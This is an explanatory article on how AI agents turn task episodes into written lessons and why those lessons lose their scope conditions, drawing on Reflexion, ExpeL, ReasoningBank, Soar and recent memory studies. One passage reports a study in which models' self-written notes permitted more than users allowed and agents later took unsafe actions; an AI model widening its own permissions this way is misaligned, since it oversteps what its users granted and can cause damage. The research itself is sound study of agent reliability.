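# What AI agents lose when they turn experience into written lessons

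## How agents turn episodes into lessons

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. At each step, it acts through a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result, and chooses its next action. Many agents improve without being retrained by writing lessons, which are short texts about what worked or went wrong in a task, and reading them before later tasks. A lesson is far shorter than the experience behind it, so it can leave out the circumstances that made an action right, the cases in which the same action would be wrong, how much evidence supports it, and the reasons for caution.

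In an invented example, an agent has to free space on a server whose disk is full. It confirms that no backup is reading the cache directory, then deletes the directory, which solves the problem. It writes the lesson "When the disk is full, delete the cache directory." The lesson records the action correctly but leaves out the check, so an agent that reads it a month later, while a backup is running, isn't told to check for one.

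### Episodes, trajectories and memory

An episode is one attempt at one task, from the request to the outcome. Its full record, with the observations, reasoning, actions and results in order, is a trajectory. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, reduce a trajectory to pairs of an observation *o* and an action *a*:

$$\tau = \langle (o_1, a_1), \dots, (o_T, a_T) \rangle$$

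In the cache example, the last pair might consist of a list of running programs with no backup in it and the command that deletes the directory. The survey describes each choice of the agent as a draw from a probability distribution:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers set by training; *I* for its standing instructions; *o* for the latest observation; and *m* for what the system has fetched from memory. An agent that learns from lessons changes *m* but not θ.

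The memory has to sit outside the model, because a language model carries nothing over from one session to the next. It can read only what is in its context window, a limited stretch of text. An external memory is a store of text, often a few files or a database, from which the system copies passages into that window. (The window can also fill up during a single long task. Many systems then replace the working history with a summary, a step known as compaction.)

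Some designers store whole trajectories. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) object that raw trajectories are "often too lengthy and noisy" to help with a new request. Trajectories also tend to be full of details specific to one task, such as the product, page and buttons involved in a purchase. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue that examples so tied to their own details carry over badly to other tasks. Designers could instead retrain the model on its experience, but that takes a lot of computation and requires access to the weights, which the makers of many leading models keep private. A written lesson takes up a few lines of the context window, works with any model that accepts text, and may transfer to other tasks.

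Luo and colleagues put the economy of this into a formula. From a batch of similar trajectories the system derives a set of rules *K* whose total length is much smaller than that of the trajectories:

$$|K| \ll \sum_{\tau} |\tau|$$

They describe *K* as "a set of universally applicable rules", but the inequality limits only length. A set of rules can satisfy it with or without the conditions of the original actions, and leaving those conditions out makes it easier to satisfy.

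### A lesson for the next attempt

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early system of this sort, applies its lessons to the same task that produced them. It has three parts: an Actor, an Evaluator and a Self-Reflection model. The Actor attempts the task and produces a trajectory, which the Evaluator scores, often only as a success or failure. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the Evaluator could be a hand-written rule that flagged any attempt in which the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions. After a failure, the Self-Reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections, then writes a short account of what went wrong and what to try instead. The system stores this account, resets the environment and lets the Actor try again with the account in its context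 window. Shinn and colleagues usually kept only one to three reflections so that the text would fit.

In one example, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It took the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then went to desk 2 and tried unsuccessfully to switch on a lamp there. Its reflection combined a rule about order (look for the lamp first, then the mug) with a fact about the room (the lamp is on desk 1). On the second attempt, the agent went to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded. It had again taken the mug first, against the rule, so it succeeded because of the fact about the room, which is useless in any other room.

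Shinn and colleagues' agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 attempts. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, it scored 91%, against 80% for GPT-4 alone. On questions about Wikipedia articles, written reflections raised the score by eight percentage points more than showing the agent its latest trajectory again did, an early sign that a lesson can be more useful than the record it comes from. But on WebShop, a simulated online store, the researchers stopped after four attempts because the agent did not improve and its reflections were not helpful. How useful a reflection is also depends on how accurately the attempt was judged. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, reflecting without any tests to check the code lowered the score from 60% to 52%.

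These figures are from 2023, but researchers still use the method as a baseline. In *APEX*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran it with a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, to compare it with their own system. On nine text-adventure games, Reflexion had higher final average scores than an agent without memory in all nine, and also beat an agent that kept its past transcripts in view. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working websites, Reflexion beat the memoryless agent on two of five groups of tasks and did worse on three, while the agent with the transcripts beat Reflexion on all five. So written lessons do not reliably work better than the transcripts, even when the agent repeats the same task.

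In Reflexion, the agent retries the same task from the same starting state, so a lamp that was on desk 1 is there again. Any conditions its written reflection leaves out therefore still hold. If an agent reads the lesson before a different task, some of those conditions may have changed.

### Lessons for other tasks

Later designs deliberately removed the protection, since a lesson that helps only with its own task has little value once the task is done. In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) compare their agent to a student who practises for an exam and then sits it once. The agent works through training tasks with Reflexion's retries, and the system saves every trajectory. A language model then reads the trajectories in batches. Some batches pair a failed attempt with a successful one at the same task so that the model can identify the mistake, while others group successes from different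 tasks so that it can find shared habits. After each batch, the model can add a rule to a running list, rewrite one, or vote one up or down. At test time, the agent sees the whole list and the successful trajectories most similar to the current task.

ExpeL gives each rule a count that starts at two, rises when the model upvotes or rewrites the rule, and falls when the model downvotes it. The system deletes a rule when its count reaches zero. Zhao and colleagues added the count because even a successful trajectory can be a poor one and mislead the model that draws rules from it. The count is the closest these early designs come to measuring the support for a rule, but it is a rough measure. It tallies the opinions of the same model that writes the rules, and a rewrite raises it even if the rewrite changes the rule's meaning.

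Wang and colleagues' system, Agent Workflow Memory, uses only successful trajectories and extracts routines instead of rules. It looks for sequences that many tasks share, such as looking up a product in a shop, and replaces specific values with variables, so that "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". Each workflow has a short description and a series of steps. Some steps describe the page as well as the action, and some workflows start with a condition, such as the agent already being on a site's search results page. The system also builds a separate collection of workflows for each website. This is another scope condition, but the software enforces it, so the text doesn't have to mention it.

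With GPT-4, this agent solved 35.5% of the WebArena tasks, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier autonomous agent. To test whether the workflows helped with tasks that weren't near-copies of the ones they came from, Wang and colleagues drew a subset in which no two tasks shared a template. The agent solved 33.2% of those, compared with 20.5% for a comparable agent without workflows. So lessons can transfer, at least between different tasks on the same websites. The researchers also report a limit they found when they turned workflows into fixed functions that the agent could call. A flight-booking function typed in a city and continued without choosing from the menu of nearby airports that the site had opened.

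ReasoningBank, the system of Ouyang and colleagues, returned to learning from failures as well as successes, with separate instructions for each. After each task, the agent's own model judges without an answer key whether the attempt succeeded. It then explains why a successful approach worked, or what caused a failure and how to prevent it. The model writes these lessons as at most three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short body. For a new task, the system finds the most similar earlier task and puts its items into the agent's instructions. Ouyang and colleagues left out consolidation, so the system adds new items without rewriting stored lessons by merging them with each other or with new episodes.

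Such a system can lose information before it writes a lesson. Because web pages are so long, Ouyang and colleagues represent a trajectory using the agent's reasoning instead of its observations. If the agent saw something on a page but never mentioned it, the lesson can't include it. In the cache example, the lesson would also omit the missing backup if the agent had glanced at the list of running programs and gone on without comment.

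On average, the lessons help. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebArena, the agent solved 40.5% of tasks without memory, 42.1% with raw trajectories, 44.1% with workflows and 48.8% with ReasoningBank. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ReasoningBank again did best, at 46.3%, but workflows (40.8%) did slightly worse than no memory (41.7%). These averages combine the tasks that a lesson helped the agent solve with those it caused the agent to fail. A task that the agent solves without memory but fails with it is a regression, and a memory can cause many regressions even when the average rises.

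### General insights in a few sentences

Designers tell the model how to write its lessons, and their instructions strongly favour generality. Zhao and colleagues tell the model to keep its rules "GENERAL and HIGH LEVEL" and add, "Do not mention the trials in the rules". They also tell it to rewrite a rule if it is "not general enough" or can otherwise be improved. The second condition allows the model to narrow a rule that claims too much, but the only fault specified is too little generality.

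Wang and colleagues ask the model to generalize by using variables: "Represent the non-fixed elements (input text, button strings) with descriptive variable names". The model has to decide which elements are fixed. This is easy for a product name, but harder for a value that looks incidental when the success depended on it.

The instructions printed in the ReasoningBank paper set an item's content at "1-3 sentences" and include the rule "Do not mention specific websites, queries, or string contents". Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, found different wording in the code that Ouyang and colleagues released. The released version asks for concrete procedures instead of abstract principles, though it still bars product names and literal text from the task. It also asks for the one-sentence description to state "when or when NOT to use the memory item", which is the only explicit request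 for scope conditions in any of these instructions. This request may have little effect because, according to the ReasoningBank paper, each item enters the agent's prompt as its title and content. If the released software does the same, a condition that appears only in the description never reaches the agent.

There are good reasons to instruct a model to leave out particulars. The name of a product that one customer wanted is irrelevant to the next customer, and a system that stored every such detail would have recreated the trajectory. But a condition that the advice depends on looks much like any other detail. "No backup was reading the directory" is a fact about one afternoon on one server, and it is also what made the deletion safe. None of the instructions requires the model to drop such facts, but a model told to leave out particulars must work out which of them the advice depends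 on.

*ReasoningBank* (Yan and Lee, 2026), Google's plain-language account of the system, contrasts a mere procedure, clicking a "Load More" button, with a better lesson that an agent might draw from a failure. The lesson is to "always verify the current page identifier first" to avoid getting caught in endless scrolling. It keeps the reason for the precaution, which is valuable, but the word "always" also makes it a rule without exceptions.

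### Notes in commercial agents

Several commercial programming agents now write notes for themselves. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code starts each session with a fresh context window and carries knowledge over through instructions that the user writes and an "auto memory" that the agent writes. The agent's notes include build commands, debugging insights and the user's preferences. At the start of a session, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main file, whichever comes first, and the agent opens longer notes when it needs them.

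OpenAI's Codex can generate memories in the background from earlier conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, these can include recurring workflows and "known pitfalls." The feature is off by default, and OpenAI advises teams to use their own documentation for rules that must always apply. GitHub's Copilot stores facts about a codebase with citations to the lines of code that support them. GitHub says the agent checks those lines before it uses a fact, and the system deletes facts that go unused for 28 days.

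Much of this is closer to a list of facts than to advice drawn from success and failure. The debugging insights and the pitfalls are closest to lessons in ReasoningBank's sense. The notes appear to help. In a trial with real users, GitHub (2026) found that developers merged 90% of the changes its coding agent proposed when the agent had memories, and 83% when it had none.

### The parts of a complete lesson

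A lesson that kept everything that limited the original experience would have six parts. The table illustrates each part with the cache example.

| Part | What it records | In the cache episode | In the written lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope conditions | The circumstances that must hold for the advice to be right | The disk is full, and no backup is reading the cache directory | Only the full disk |
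| Action | What to do | Delete the cache directory | Present |
| Expected effect | The result the action should bring | Free space on the disk | Absent |
| Exceptions | Cases that look covered but in which the advice is wrong | A backup is reading the directory | Absent |
| Evidential status | How many episodes support the lesson, how certain it is, and whether luck could explain the outcome | One episode, one success | Absent |
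| Source | Where to find the episodes behind the lesson | The stored trajectory | Absent |

Scope conditions and exceptions overlap here because both involve the backup. They differ when a lesson has a broad scope condition and a few known exceptions to it. A lesson that lacks either may be overbroad, meaning its wording covers cases where its advice is wrong. The cache lesson is overbroad because it covers every full disk, including one on a server in the middle of a backup.

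Existing systems record some of these parts. ReasoningBank stores the original trajectory beside the items, although the agent sees only the items. GitHub's sample note has four fields, including a *fact* (the version number of a programming interface must match in three places), *citations* to those places, and a *reason* that explains what could break if they differ. These amount to an action, a source and something close to an expected effect. Each note also has a scope, because it applies to only one body of code. The note has no field for exceptions or for the strength of the evidence. Citations are also more useful for conditions that can be checked in the code. An agent can reread a line to see whether a version number still matches, but not to find out whether a backup is running at that moment.

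A complete lesson can be short. A fuller version of the cache lesson could read: "When the disk is full and no backup is reading the cache directory, delete the directory to free space. Do not delete it while a backup is reading it. This worked once, in the episode stored as number 12." This version has 39 words, compared with nine in the original, and still fits within the three sentences that ReasoningBank allows.

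## Why an episode does not show where its lesson applies

If a complete lesson about the cache fits into 39 words, a model could in principle write one every time. There is nonetheless a general argument that lessons drawn from experience will tend to lose their scope conditions, whichever model writes them. It has three premises:

1. The outcome of an episode does not show which of its circumstances mattered.
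2. A precaution looks useless in every episode in which its hazard does not occur.
3. If brevity and average success are the measure of a lesson, its writer gains by cutting conditions that rarely matter.

If all three premises hold, a writer often can't tell from an episode which conditions to keep, and has a reason to drop the ones it is unsure about. Each premise rests on assumptions that sometimes fail.

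### One success fits many rules

Suppose the agent in the cache example records ten yes-or-no features of the server: the disk is full, no backup is reading the directory, the web server is idle, it is afternoon, and so on. It deletes the directory, and the task succeeds. Suppose also that deletion works whenever certain of these features have the values they had that afternoon, and that the rest make no difference. Each feature is then either required or not, so the number of possible sets of requirements is

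$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

The successful deletion is consistent with every possible lesson, from the narrowest, that deletion works only on a server that matches this one in all ten respects, to the broadest, that it works on any server.

A second success narrows the choice. If the second server shared six of the ten values with the first, the four features that differed can't be required, because deletion worked both times. That leaves 2⁶, or 64, possible sets of requirements. More successes can rule out more of these, but never the empty set, since a rule without conditions fits every success. Successes can therefore show that a condition is unnecessary, but not that one is necessary. They also can't distinguish a requirement from a feature that never changes. If no backup was running on either server, "no backup" stays among the six shared values, along with irrelevant details such as the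 time of day.

This count is low because it rests on simple assumptions. If deletion could depend on the ten features in any way (the web server might matter only in the afternoon, say), 2¹⁰²³ rules would fit one success, a number with 308 digits. The feature that mattered may also be missing from the record. ReasoningBank, for example, keeps only the agent's reasoning and leaves out what it observed.

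### Near misses

The most useful evidence would be a failure that differs from a success in just one feature. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), Patrick Winston described a program that learns from such cases, which he called near misses.

In a later lecture, Winston explained the method with toy blocks and an imaginary Martian who has never seen an arch. The first example is two upright blocks with a third on top. Winston said this would give the Martian some idea of what might matter, but "you'd have no idea what's really important". The second example uses the same blocks, but the uprights no longer support the third. It is not an arch, and the missing support is the only difference, so the program changes "support" in its description to "must support". In the next near miss, the uprights are touching, so the program adds "must not touch".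 Further examples loosen the description. An arch with a red top instead of a white one shows that the top can be either colour, and an arch with a wedge on top shows that the top need not be a brick.

"Must not touch" is the same kind of condition as "no backup is running". The program's description of the first arch had no entry about touching because there was no contact between the uprights to record. The condition became apparent only in a case that broke it.

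In the ten-feature example, a failure that differs from the first success in one feature proves that this feature is required, which cuts the 1,024 sets to 512. A failure that differs in four features proves only that at least one of the four is required, which rules out 64 sets and leaves 960. Ten further attempts, each with one feature changed from the original, would show exactly which features are required.

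A version of Winston's program from the University of Edinburgh represents its remaining uncertainty as the gap between two descriptions. After the first arch, one description contains every detail of that arch and the other contains nothing. The program then prompts the user for more examples and near misses until the two descriptions match. Many agents write their lesson after a single episode, when the gap would still be at its widest.

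Agents seldom get the series of cases that would show where a lesson applies. Winston's program had "a teacher who's eager for the student to learn", whereas an agent's tasks come from users who want something done. Some of the necessary experiments would also be reckless, such as deleting a directory while a backup is reading it. ExpeL compares failed and successful attempts at the same task from the same starting state. Since the circumstances are the same, the comparison can reveal a wrong action but not whether a circumstance mattered. To find that out, the agent would have to take the same action in different circumstances.

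### Precautions against rare hazards

Checking for a running backup before deleting a directory usually changes nothing. The agent lists the running programs, finds no backup among them, and deletes the directory. An agent that skips the check gets the same result slightly sooner, so a model that compares the two trajectories will find nothing in the outcomes to suggest that the check is worth keeping.

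How long this lasts depends on how rare the hazard is. If a backup is running in a share *p* of tasks, and the tasks are independent of each other, the probability that *n* episodes include no backup is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a backup in 1 task in 100 and fifty episodes, this gives

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

So an agent with fifty episodes has about a 60% chance of never having encountered a backup. It would need about 300 episodes to bring that chance down to 5%. Fifty episodes without a backup also don't show that the hazard is very rare. Even if a backup were running in 1 task in 17, an agent would see none in fifty episodes about 5% of the time.

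Agents also face more than one hazard. If there are twenty, each present in 1 task in 100, fifty episodes will on average leave twelve of them unseen. A writer may well have seen the hazard behind any one precaution, but it will almost certainly have no evidence for some of the precautions it needs.

An agent is likely to encounter a common hazard in its own episodes. If a backup is running during 1 task in 10, the chance that fifty episodes include none is about half of one percent, so the agent will almost certainly see why it should check for one. This calculation assumes that tasks are independent. When they aren't, the agent is usually less likely to see the hazard in advance. If backups run at night and the agent works during the day, a thousand episodes may include none, and its first night task may coincide with one.

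### The price of a ten-second check

Suppose the check for a backup takes ten seconds, and that deleting the directory during a backup always ruins the backup, which then takes four hours of work to put right. With a backup running in 1 task in 100, skipping the check costs on average

$$0.01 \times 14{,}400 \text{ seconds} = 144 \text{ seconds per task}$$

to save ten. The check is worth about fourteen times what it costs. At this rate of backups, it would pay for itself as long as a ruined backup cost more than about 17 minutes.

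Suppose a designer compares the lesson with the check and the lesson without it on fifty tasks. There is a 60% chance that no backup runs during any of them. In that case, both lessons succeed equally often, and the one without the check is shorter and saves more than eight minutes. There is a 31% chance that exactly one task coincides with a backup, which lowers the shorter lesson's success rate by two percentage points. This drop is easy to mistake for noise, because the standard error of a success rate measured on fifty tasks is almost six points for an agent that solves 80% of its tasks. The designer would need roughly 25,000 tasks per lesson to reliably detect the true average difference of one point, if each lesson ran on its own set of tasks. Even then, the test would miss the difference if it checked only whether the disk had free space, because a deletion that ruined a backup would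 still count as a success.

The same incentive can be put in general terms. Let a lesson's score be its average success rate minus a penalty λ for each word. Cutting a condition of *w* words that matters in a share *p* of tasks saves λ*w* and costs at most *p*, so the cut raises the score whenever

$$\lambda w > p$$

The size of the harm doesn't appear in this inequality. A ruined backup counts the same as a failed product search.

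Designers could choose a different measure from the one in this premise. If the score counted the hours lost as well as the successes, the check would easily score highest. The systems described so far also don't grade each lesson by a formula like this one. The pressure on them is less direct, and comes from instructions to write short, general items and from benchmarks that report average success. Rules for clearing memory can have a similar effect. For example, Copilot's 28-day limit on unused facts would remove a note about a yearly task long before the task came up again.

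### What the writer already knows

The argument so far covers only what an episode shows, but a language model writing a lesson can also draw on its training data, which will have included many accounts of servers and backups. It could add "check that nothing is reading the directory" to the cache lesson even if the agent had never made the check. It can also dismiss most of the 1,024 sets at once, because its training gives no reason to expect that deleting files works only in the afternoon.

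In the 1980s, researchers built learning programs on this principle and called the method explanation-based learning. Such a program uses general knowledge of a subject to explain why one example worked, and keeps only the features used in the explanation, so it can learn from a single example without near misses. However, its knowledge of the subject has to be complete and correct, as Laird (1990) points out in *Correcting and Extending Domain Knowledge Using Outside Guidance*.

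A language model's broad knowledge of servers won't include the fact that the backup on this particular server reads from the cache directory. That has to come from the episode or from someone who knows the machine. So background knowledge helps more with hazards that many people have written about than with local ones. It can also lead the model to add unnecessary conditions that sound sensible. Unless the lesson records where each condition came from, a later reader can't tell a guess from something the agent observed.

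### No list of conditions is complete

Even a writer with perfect knowledge could not list every condition. John McCarthy calls this the qualification problem in *Circumscription*, a paper on how computer programs could reason by common sense. His example is crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Adding many such qualifications makes the rule unworkable, and people can always think of another that it leaves out.

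McCarthy imagines posing a well-known puzzle to an uncooperative listener to show that the list has no natural end. In the puzzle, six people must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The listener suggests a bridge, then a helicopter after McCarthy rules out bridges. When told the intended solution, the listener objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, and then that a sea monster might swallow it.

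McCarthy's answer is to give the rule a general exception, so that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. The program then assumes that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has. It concludes that the boat is usable if those facts don't imply a leak or a missing oar, and it withdraws that conclusion if it later learns of a leak. McCarthy concedes that such a rule, read literally, conveys no information, since it seems to mean only that a tool works unless it doesn't, but it is useful because it suggests a plan. He also distinguishes puzzles, where the assumption is part of the rules, from real life, where it is only a conjecture. A program could act on that conjecture at once or, more cautiously, look for further facts first.

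Every lesson leaves out some conditions, so an omission isn't a fault in itself. The cache lesson doesn't need to mention that the server has electricity, but it does need to mention the backup, because the agent checked for one, backups are common enough to matter, and the damage would be serious. Rewriting the lesson as "delete the cache directory unless something prevents it" would not replace that condition. The agent may well know from its training that a running backup counts as an obstacle, but nothing in that wording would prompt it to look for one.

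McCarthy thinks probabilities alone can't solve the problem either, because people usually settle on the normal reading of a situation before they have thought of sea monsters, let alone estimated how likely they are. The figure of 1 task in 100 for backups has the same limitation, because someone has to think of backups before anyone can estimate how often they run.

### Overgeneral rules in Soar

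The loss of conditions predates language models. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes Soar, which dates from the 1980s, as providing fixed building blocks for AI agents with abilities approaching those of people. A Soar agent works by if-then rules. When its rules don't settle what to do next, it opens a subgoal, works out an answer in a temporary workspace, and returns the result. A process called chunking then writes a new rule that produces the same result in one step.

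Chunking builds a new rule's conditions from the parts of the original situation that the agent examined while working on the subgoal, according to a September 1985 Xerox PARC report on *Soar*. The program has an exact record of these parts, so it doesn't have to guess from the outcome which circumstances mattered. Even so, Soar's creators, John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell, were already writing about overgeneral rules in 1986. *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the current Soar manual, defines these as rules that can apply where the original reasoning would never have taken place.

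One cause is that Soar can drop a test for something's absence when it writes a new rule. Suppose a Soar agent handles the cache task by going through the running programs and marking in its workspace each one that is reading the directory. If it finds no mark, it deletes the directory. When Soar writes the new rule, it traces each thing the agent used back to the rule that created it, and from there to the original situation. No rule created the missing mark, so Soar has nothing to trace and leaves the test out. The new rule then deletes the directory whether or not a backup is reading it. Soar would have kept the condition if the agent had tested the original situation directly for the absence of a backup. The 1985 report already describes this restriction in a footnote.

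Other conditions can drop out in similar ways. An agent may rank one option as the worst and choose it only when the others have run out. By default, the new rule leaves out this ranking, so it may apply that option while others remain. Facts that the agent recalls from long-term memory into its workspace don't become conditions either. However, Soar doesn't add the rule if a random choice contributed to the result.

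Users can tell Soar to reject any rule learned from reasoning that relied on something being absent from the workspace. According to the Soar manual, tests for absence are often harmless, and in some agents they are so common that this setting prevents the agent from learning any rules. The setting is therefore off by default. The alternative is to redesign the agent so that whatever it tests for is part of the original situation, which means more rules to learn. Designers also have good reason to want general rules. On an arithmetic task, an older version of Soar learned 1,263 narrow rules, while the current version learns eight.

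Results from Soar suggest that a lesson can lose its conditions even when the writer isn't careless and has an exact record of its own reasoning. A language model that writes lessons has only a transcript, which may not mention the check. But it can recognize from general knowledge that a missing backup mattered, which chunking cannot do.

Soar had trouble recovering from an incorrect rule once the rule was in memory, as Laird acknowledged in the abstract of a January 1988 talk. *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar* (Laird, 1988) describes a solution that corrected the agent's decisions instead of its long-term knowledge, so the faulty rule stayed in memory.

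## Lessons applied where they do not hold

Written lessons can be too general, as Soar's rules can. Such a lesson, like the short cache lesson, is at least right for the cases it came from.

A false lesson is wrong even in the situation it came from. Suppose the agent had restarted the web server just as another program deleted its own files. The lesson "Restart the web server to free disk space" would be false, and adding conditions could not make it true. An agent can also misread a sound lesson. It might decide that the fuller cache lesson, with its condition about backups, also permits deleting the log directory.

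Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, separate errors of writing from errors of reading. Let sc(*H*) be the situations in which a lesson drawn from the history *H* holds, and sc(*m*) the situations that the written memory *m* covers. The memory is overbroad if it covers any situation in which the lesson doesn't hold:

$$\mathrm{sc}(m) \setminus \mathrm{sc}(H) \neq \emptyset$$

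If the agent acts on the memory in a situation outside sc(*m*), the error is in how the agent read it. If the lesson itself is too broad, an agent that follows it exactly does harm each time a situation it wrongly covers comes up.

An agent can't tell that a lesson is too broad from the episode that taught it, because the lesson is true there. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a puzzle game in which the action that brings two markers together on level 4 has the opposite effect on level 5, and the direction flips again on level 6. In all three runs with Claude Opus 5, the agent used the level-4 direction on level 5. In one run, it corrected the direction and then used the corrected one on level 6, which was also wrong. In the other two, it had rewritten its script so that it had to supply the direction each time, and on level 6 it tried both directions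 and found the right one within a few actions.

### One lesson, four kinds of task

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, measured what single lessons do inside and outside their proper scope. After each episode, their agent wrote a free-form lesson, such as a rule or a reminder. The researchers then ran the agent with and without that lesson on four groups of cases:

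- **Source replay:** the original task, with small changes that leave the solution the same.
- **Near transfer:** tasks that call for the same behaviour but differ in wording, names or context.
- **Boundary cases:** tasks that resemble the original but fall outside the lesson's scope conditions.
- **Archived successes:** tasks that the agent had already solved.

For a group *C*, the effect of a lesson *u* is the average change in score:

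$$\Delta_C(u) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{x \in C} \left[ J(\Theta \oplus u, x) - J(\Theta, x) \right]$$

Here Θ is the agent without the lesson, Θ ⊕ *u* is the same agent with lesson *u* in its memory, and *J* is the score on task *x*, which an automatic checker sets between 0 and 1. A false lesson should do badly even on source replay and near transfer, whereas an overbroad lesson should help there but lower the score in the boundary cases.

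Many of the lessons were too broad. Tang and colleagues also rated how specific each lesson was, with higher ratings for lessons that stated explicit conditions or exceptions. Broad lessons did substantially more harm than specific ones, both in boundary cases and on tasks the agent had already solved. Errors still accumulated when the agent stored only lessons that improved performance on the task they came from.

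This comparison alone doesn't prove that breadth causes the harm, because a model might write vaguer lessons about episodes it has misunderstood. The researchers therefore took lessons that helped in near transfer but did harm in boundary cases, and added a condition to each based on its failures. Many of the narrower lessons kept much of their benefit and did less harm. But the researchers retested them on the same cases that had suggested the conditions, so the lessons might do less well on new cases.

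One calendar rule in the same paper was to edit the existing event instead of creating a new one whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". It raised the score on the tasks it was meant for by 10.4 percentage points, but the agent failed 3 of 16 cases chosen to expose overgeneralization, and its score on tasks it had already solved fell by 2.7 points. The rule also applied, for example, when a user wanted to cancel an event or add a second one. The system then narrowed it to explicit requests to change an event's time when exactly one event matches. The narrower rule gained 7.6 points, about 73% of the original benefit, and failed none of the 16 cases in a new test set built by the system. The score on solved tasks fell by 0.8 points. Sixteen cases is a small sample, though, and a rule that fails one case in six would still pass all of them about 5% of the time.

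The calendar rule was one of the candidates in a system that tests lessons before storing them. In one run, the system rejected 101 of 380 candidates even though they clearly helped on the tasks they were meant for. With these lessons, the agent failed on average 23% of the cases chosen to expose overgeneralization, and its score on tasks it had already solved fell by an average of 4.9 points. These averages are high partly because the system rejected lessons for these faults. But if the system had tested only whether lessons helped on similar tasks, it would have stored all 101.

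A lesson's wording does not always show how harmful it will be. Liang and colleagues had five Claude models write notes after users asked them to stop seeking confirmation during small coding chores. Of the 599 notes, 93.0% permitted more than the user's instruction did, by an average of about two levels on a five-level scale. Yet these ratings did not consistently predict how often agents later took unsafe actions. This may be because too few notes had the right scope to allow much comparison.

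### How closely agents copy

Boundary cases are dangerous because they look like the cases in which a lesson holds. Many memory systems choose what to show an agent by its similarity to the current task. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, an effect it calls experience-following. The paper tested three agents that store whole past solutions instead of written lessons: one writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on networked devices.

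Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so some of this resemblance would occur without copying. The effect of wrong records is better evidence of copying. The table shows the agents' success rates, in percent, when the memory was a fixed set of correct examples, when every new solution was added, and when only new solutions that matched the known answer were added.

| Agent | Fixed memory | Every solution added | Only correct solutions added |
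|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 16.9 | 13.0 | 38.9 |
| Driving | 40.5 | 32.5 | 50.9 |
| Network attacks | 60.3 | 60.0 | 63.3 |

For the first two agents, adding every solution was clearly worse than adding nothing.

A stored solution can be correct for its own task but a poor guide to the next. Xiong and colleagues started with memories that contained only correct solutions and deleted records that had often preceded failures. Accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also showed experience-following.

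*STRATA* (2026) reports an extreme case from ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. In a group of tasks where the agent has to find a living thing, a memory system called Hermes retrieved a procedure for a task that looked similar but had the opposite goal. The agent followed it word for word and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, while an agent without memory solved the task. According to the paper, concrete procedures transfer well because an agent can execute them directly, but this also makes them dangerous. Abstract advice like ReasoningBank's is safer but helps less.

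Abstract wording can still mislead an agent. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives an example from the same simulation, a lesson that a lighter, fire source or oven "may be necessary" in tasks that change a substance's state. Some of those tasks involve freezing. The word "may" makes the lesson more cautious but doesn't specify when to use heat.

### Gain and Regression

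Because an average score can hide regressions, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, measure the help and the harm separately. They run the agent three times on each task *i* without memory and let *B* be the majority outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. *M* is the outcome with memory in trial *t*. Then

$$\text{Gain} = \Pr(M_{i,t} = 1 \mid B_i = 0)$$

$$\text{Regression} = \Pr(M_{i,t} = 0 \mid B_i = 1)$$

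Gain is the share of previously failed tasks that the agent solves with memory, and regression is the share of previously solved tasks that it fails with memory.

Lee and colleagues tested Agent Workflow Memory, ReasoningBank and ExpeL with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each method built its memory once from the same training episodes, and the agent then attempted 821 other tasks, including household chores, science experiments, crafting in Minecraft, phone apps and customer service. The table shows the total counts, averaged over three trials.

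| Method | Average score | Solved, of 172 tasks failed without memory | Failed, of 649 tasks solved without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | – | – |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 81.6 | 61 | 53 |
| ReasoningBank | 81.7 | 66 | 53 |
| ExpeL | 80.3 | 62 | 64 |

All three methods raised the average score slightly, but each lowered the score on at least one set of tasks. With ExpeL, the agent began failing about as many tasks as it began solving.

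Some of these losses are due to chance. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time will usually succeed in at least two of three runs, but it will still fail one later run in five. To measure this, the researchers ran the agent without memory three more times. Averaged over the eight test sets, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had previously solved. Regression with the three existing methods was about the same or higher. Chance also turns some failures into successes, but Gain with these methods was 7 to 14 percentage points higher than in the reruns. So the lessons helped with tasks that the agent usually failed but did not make it more reliable on the others. Memory can also do harm when Regression is near the level of chance, if it prevents some failures and causes others.

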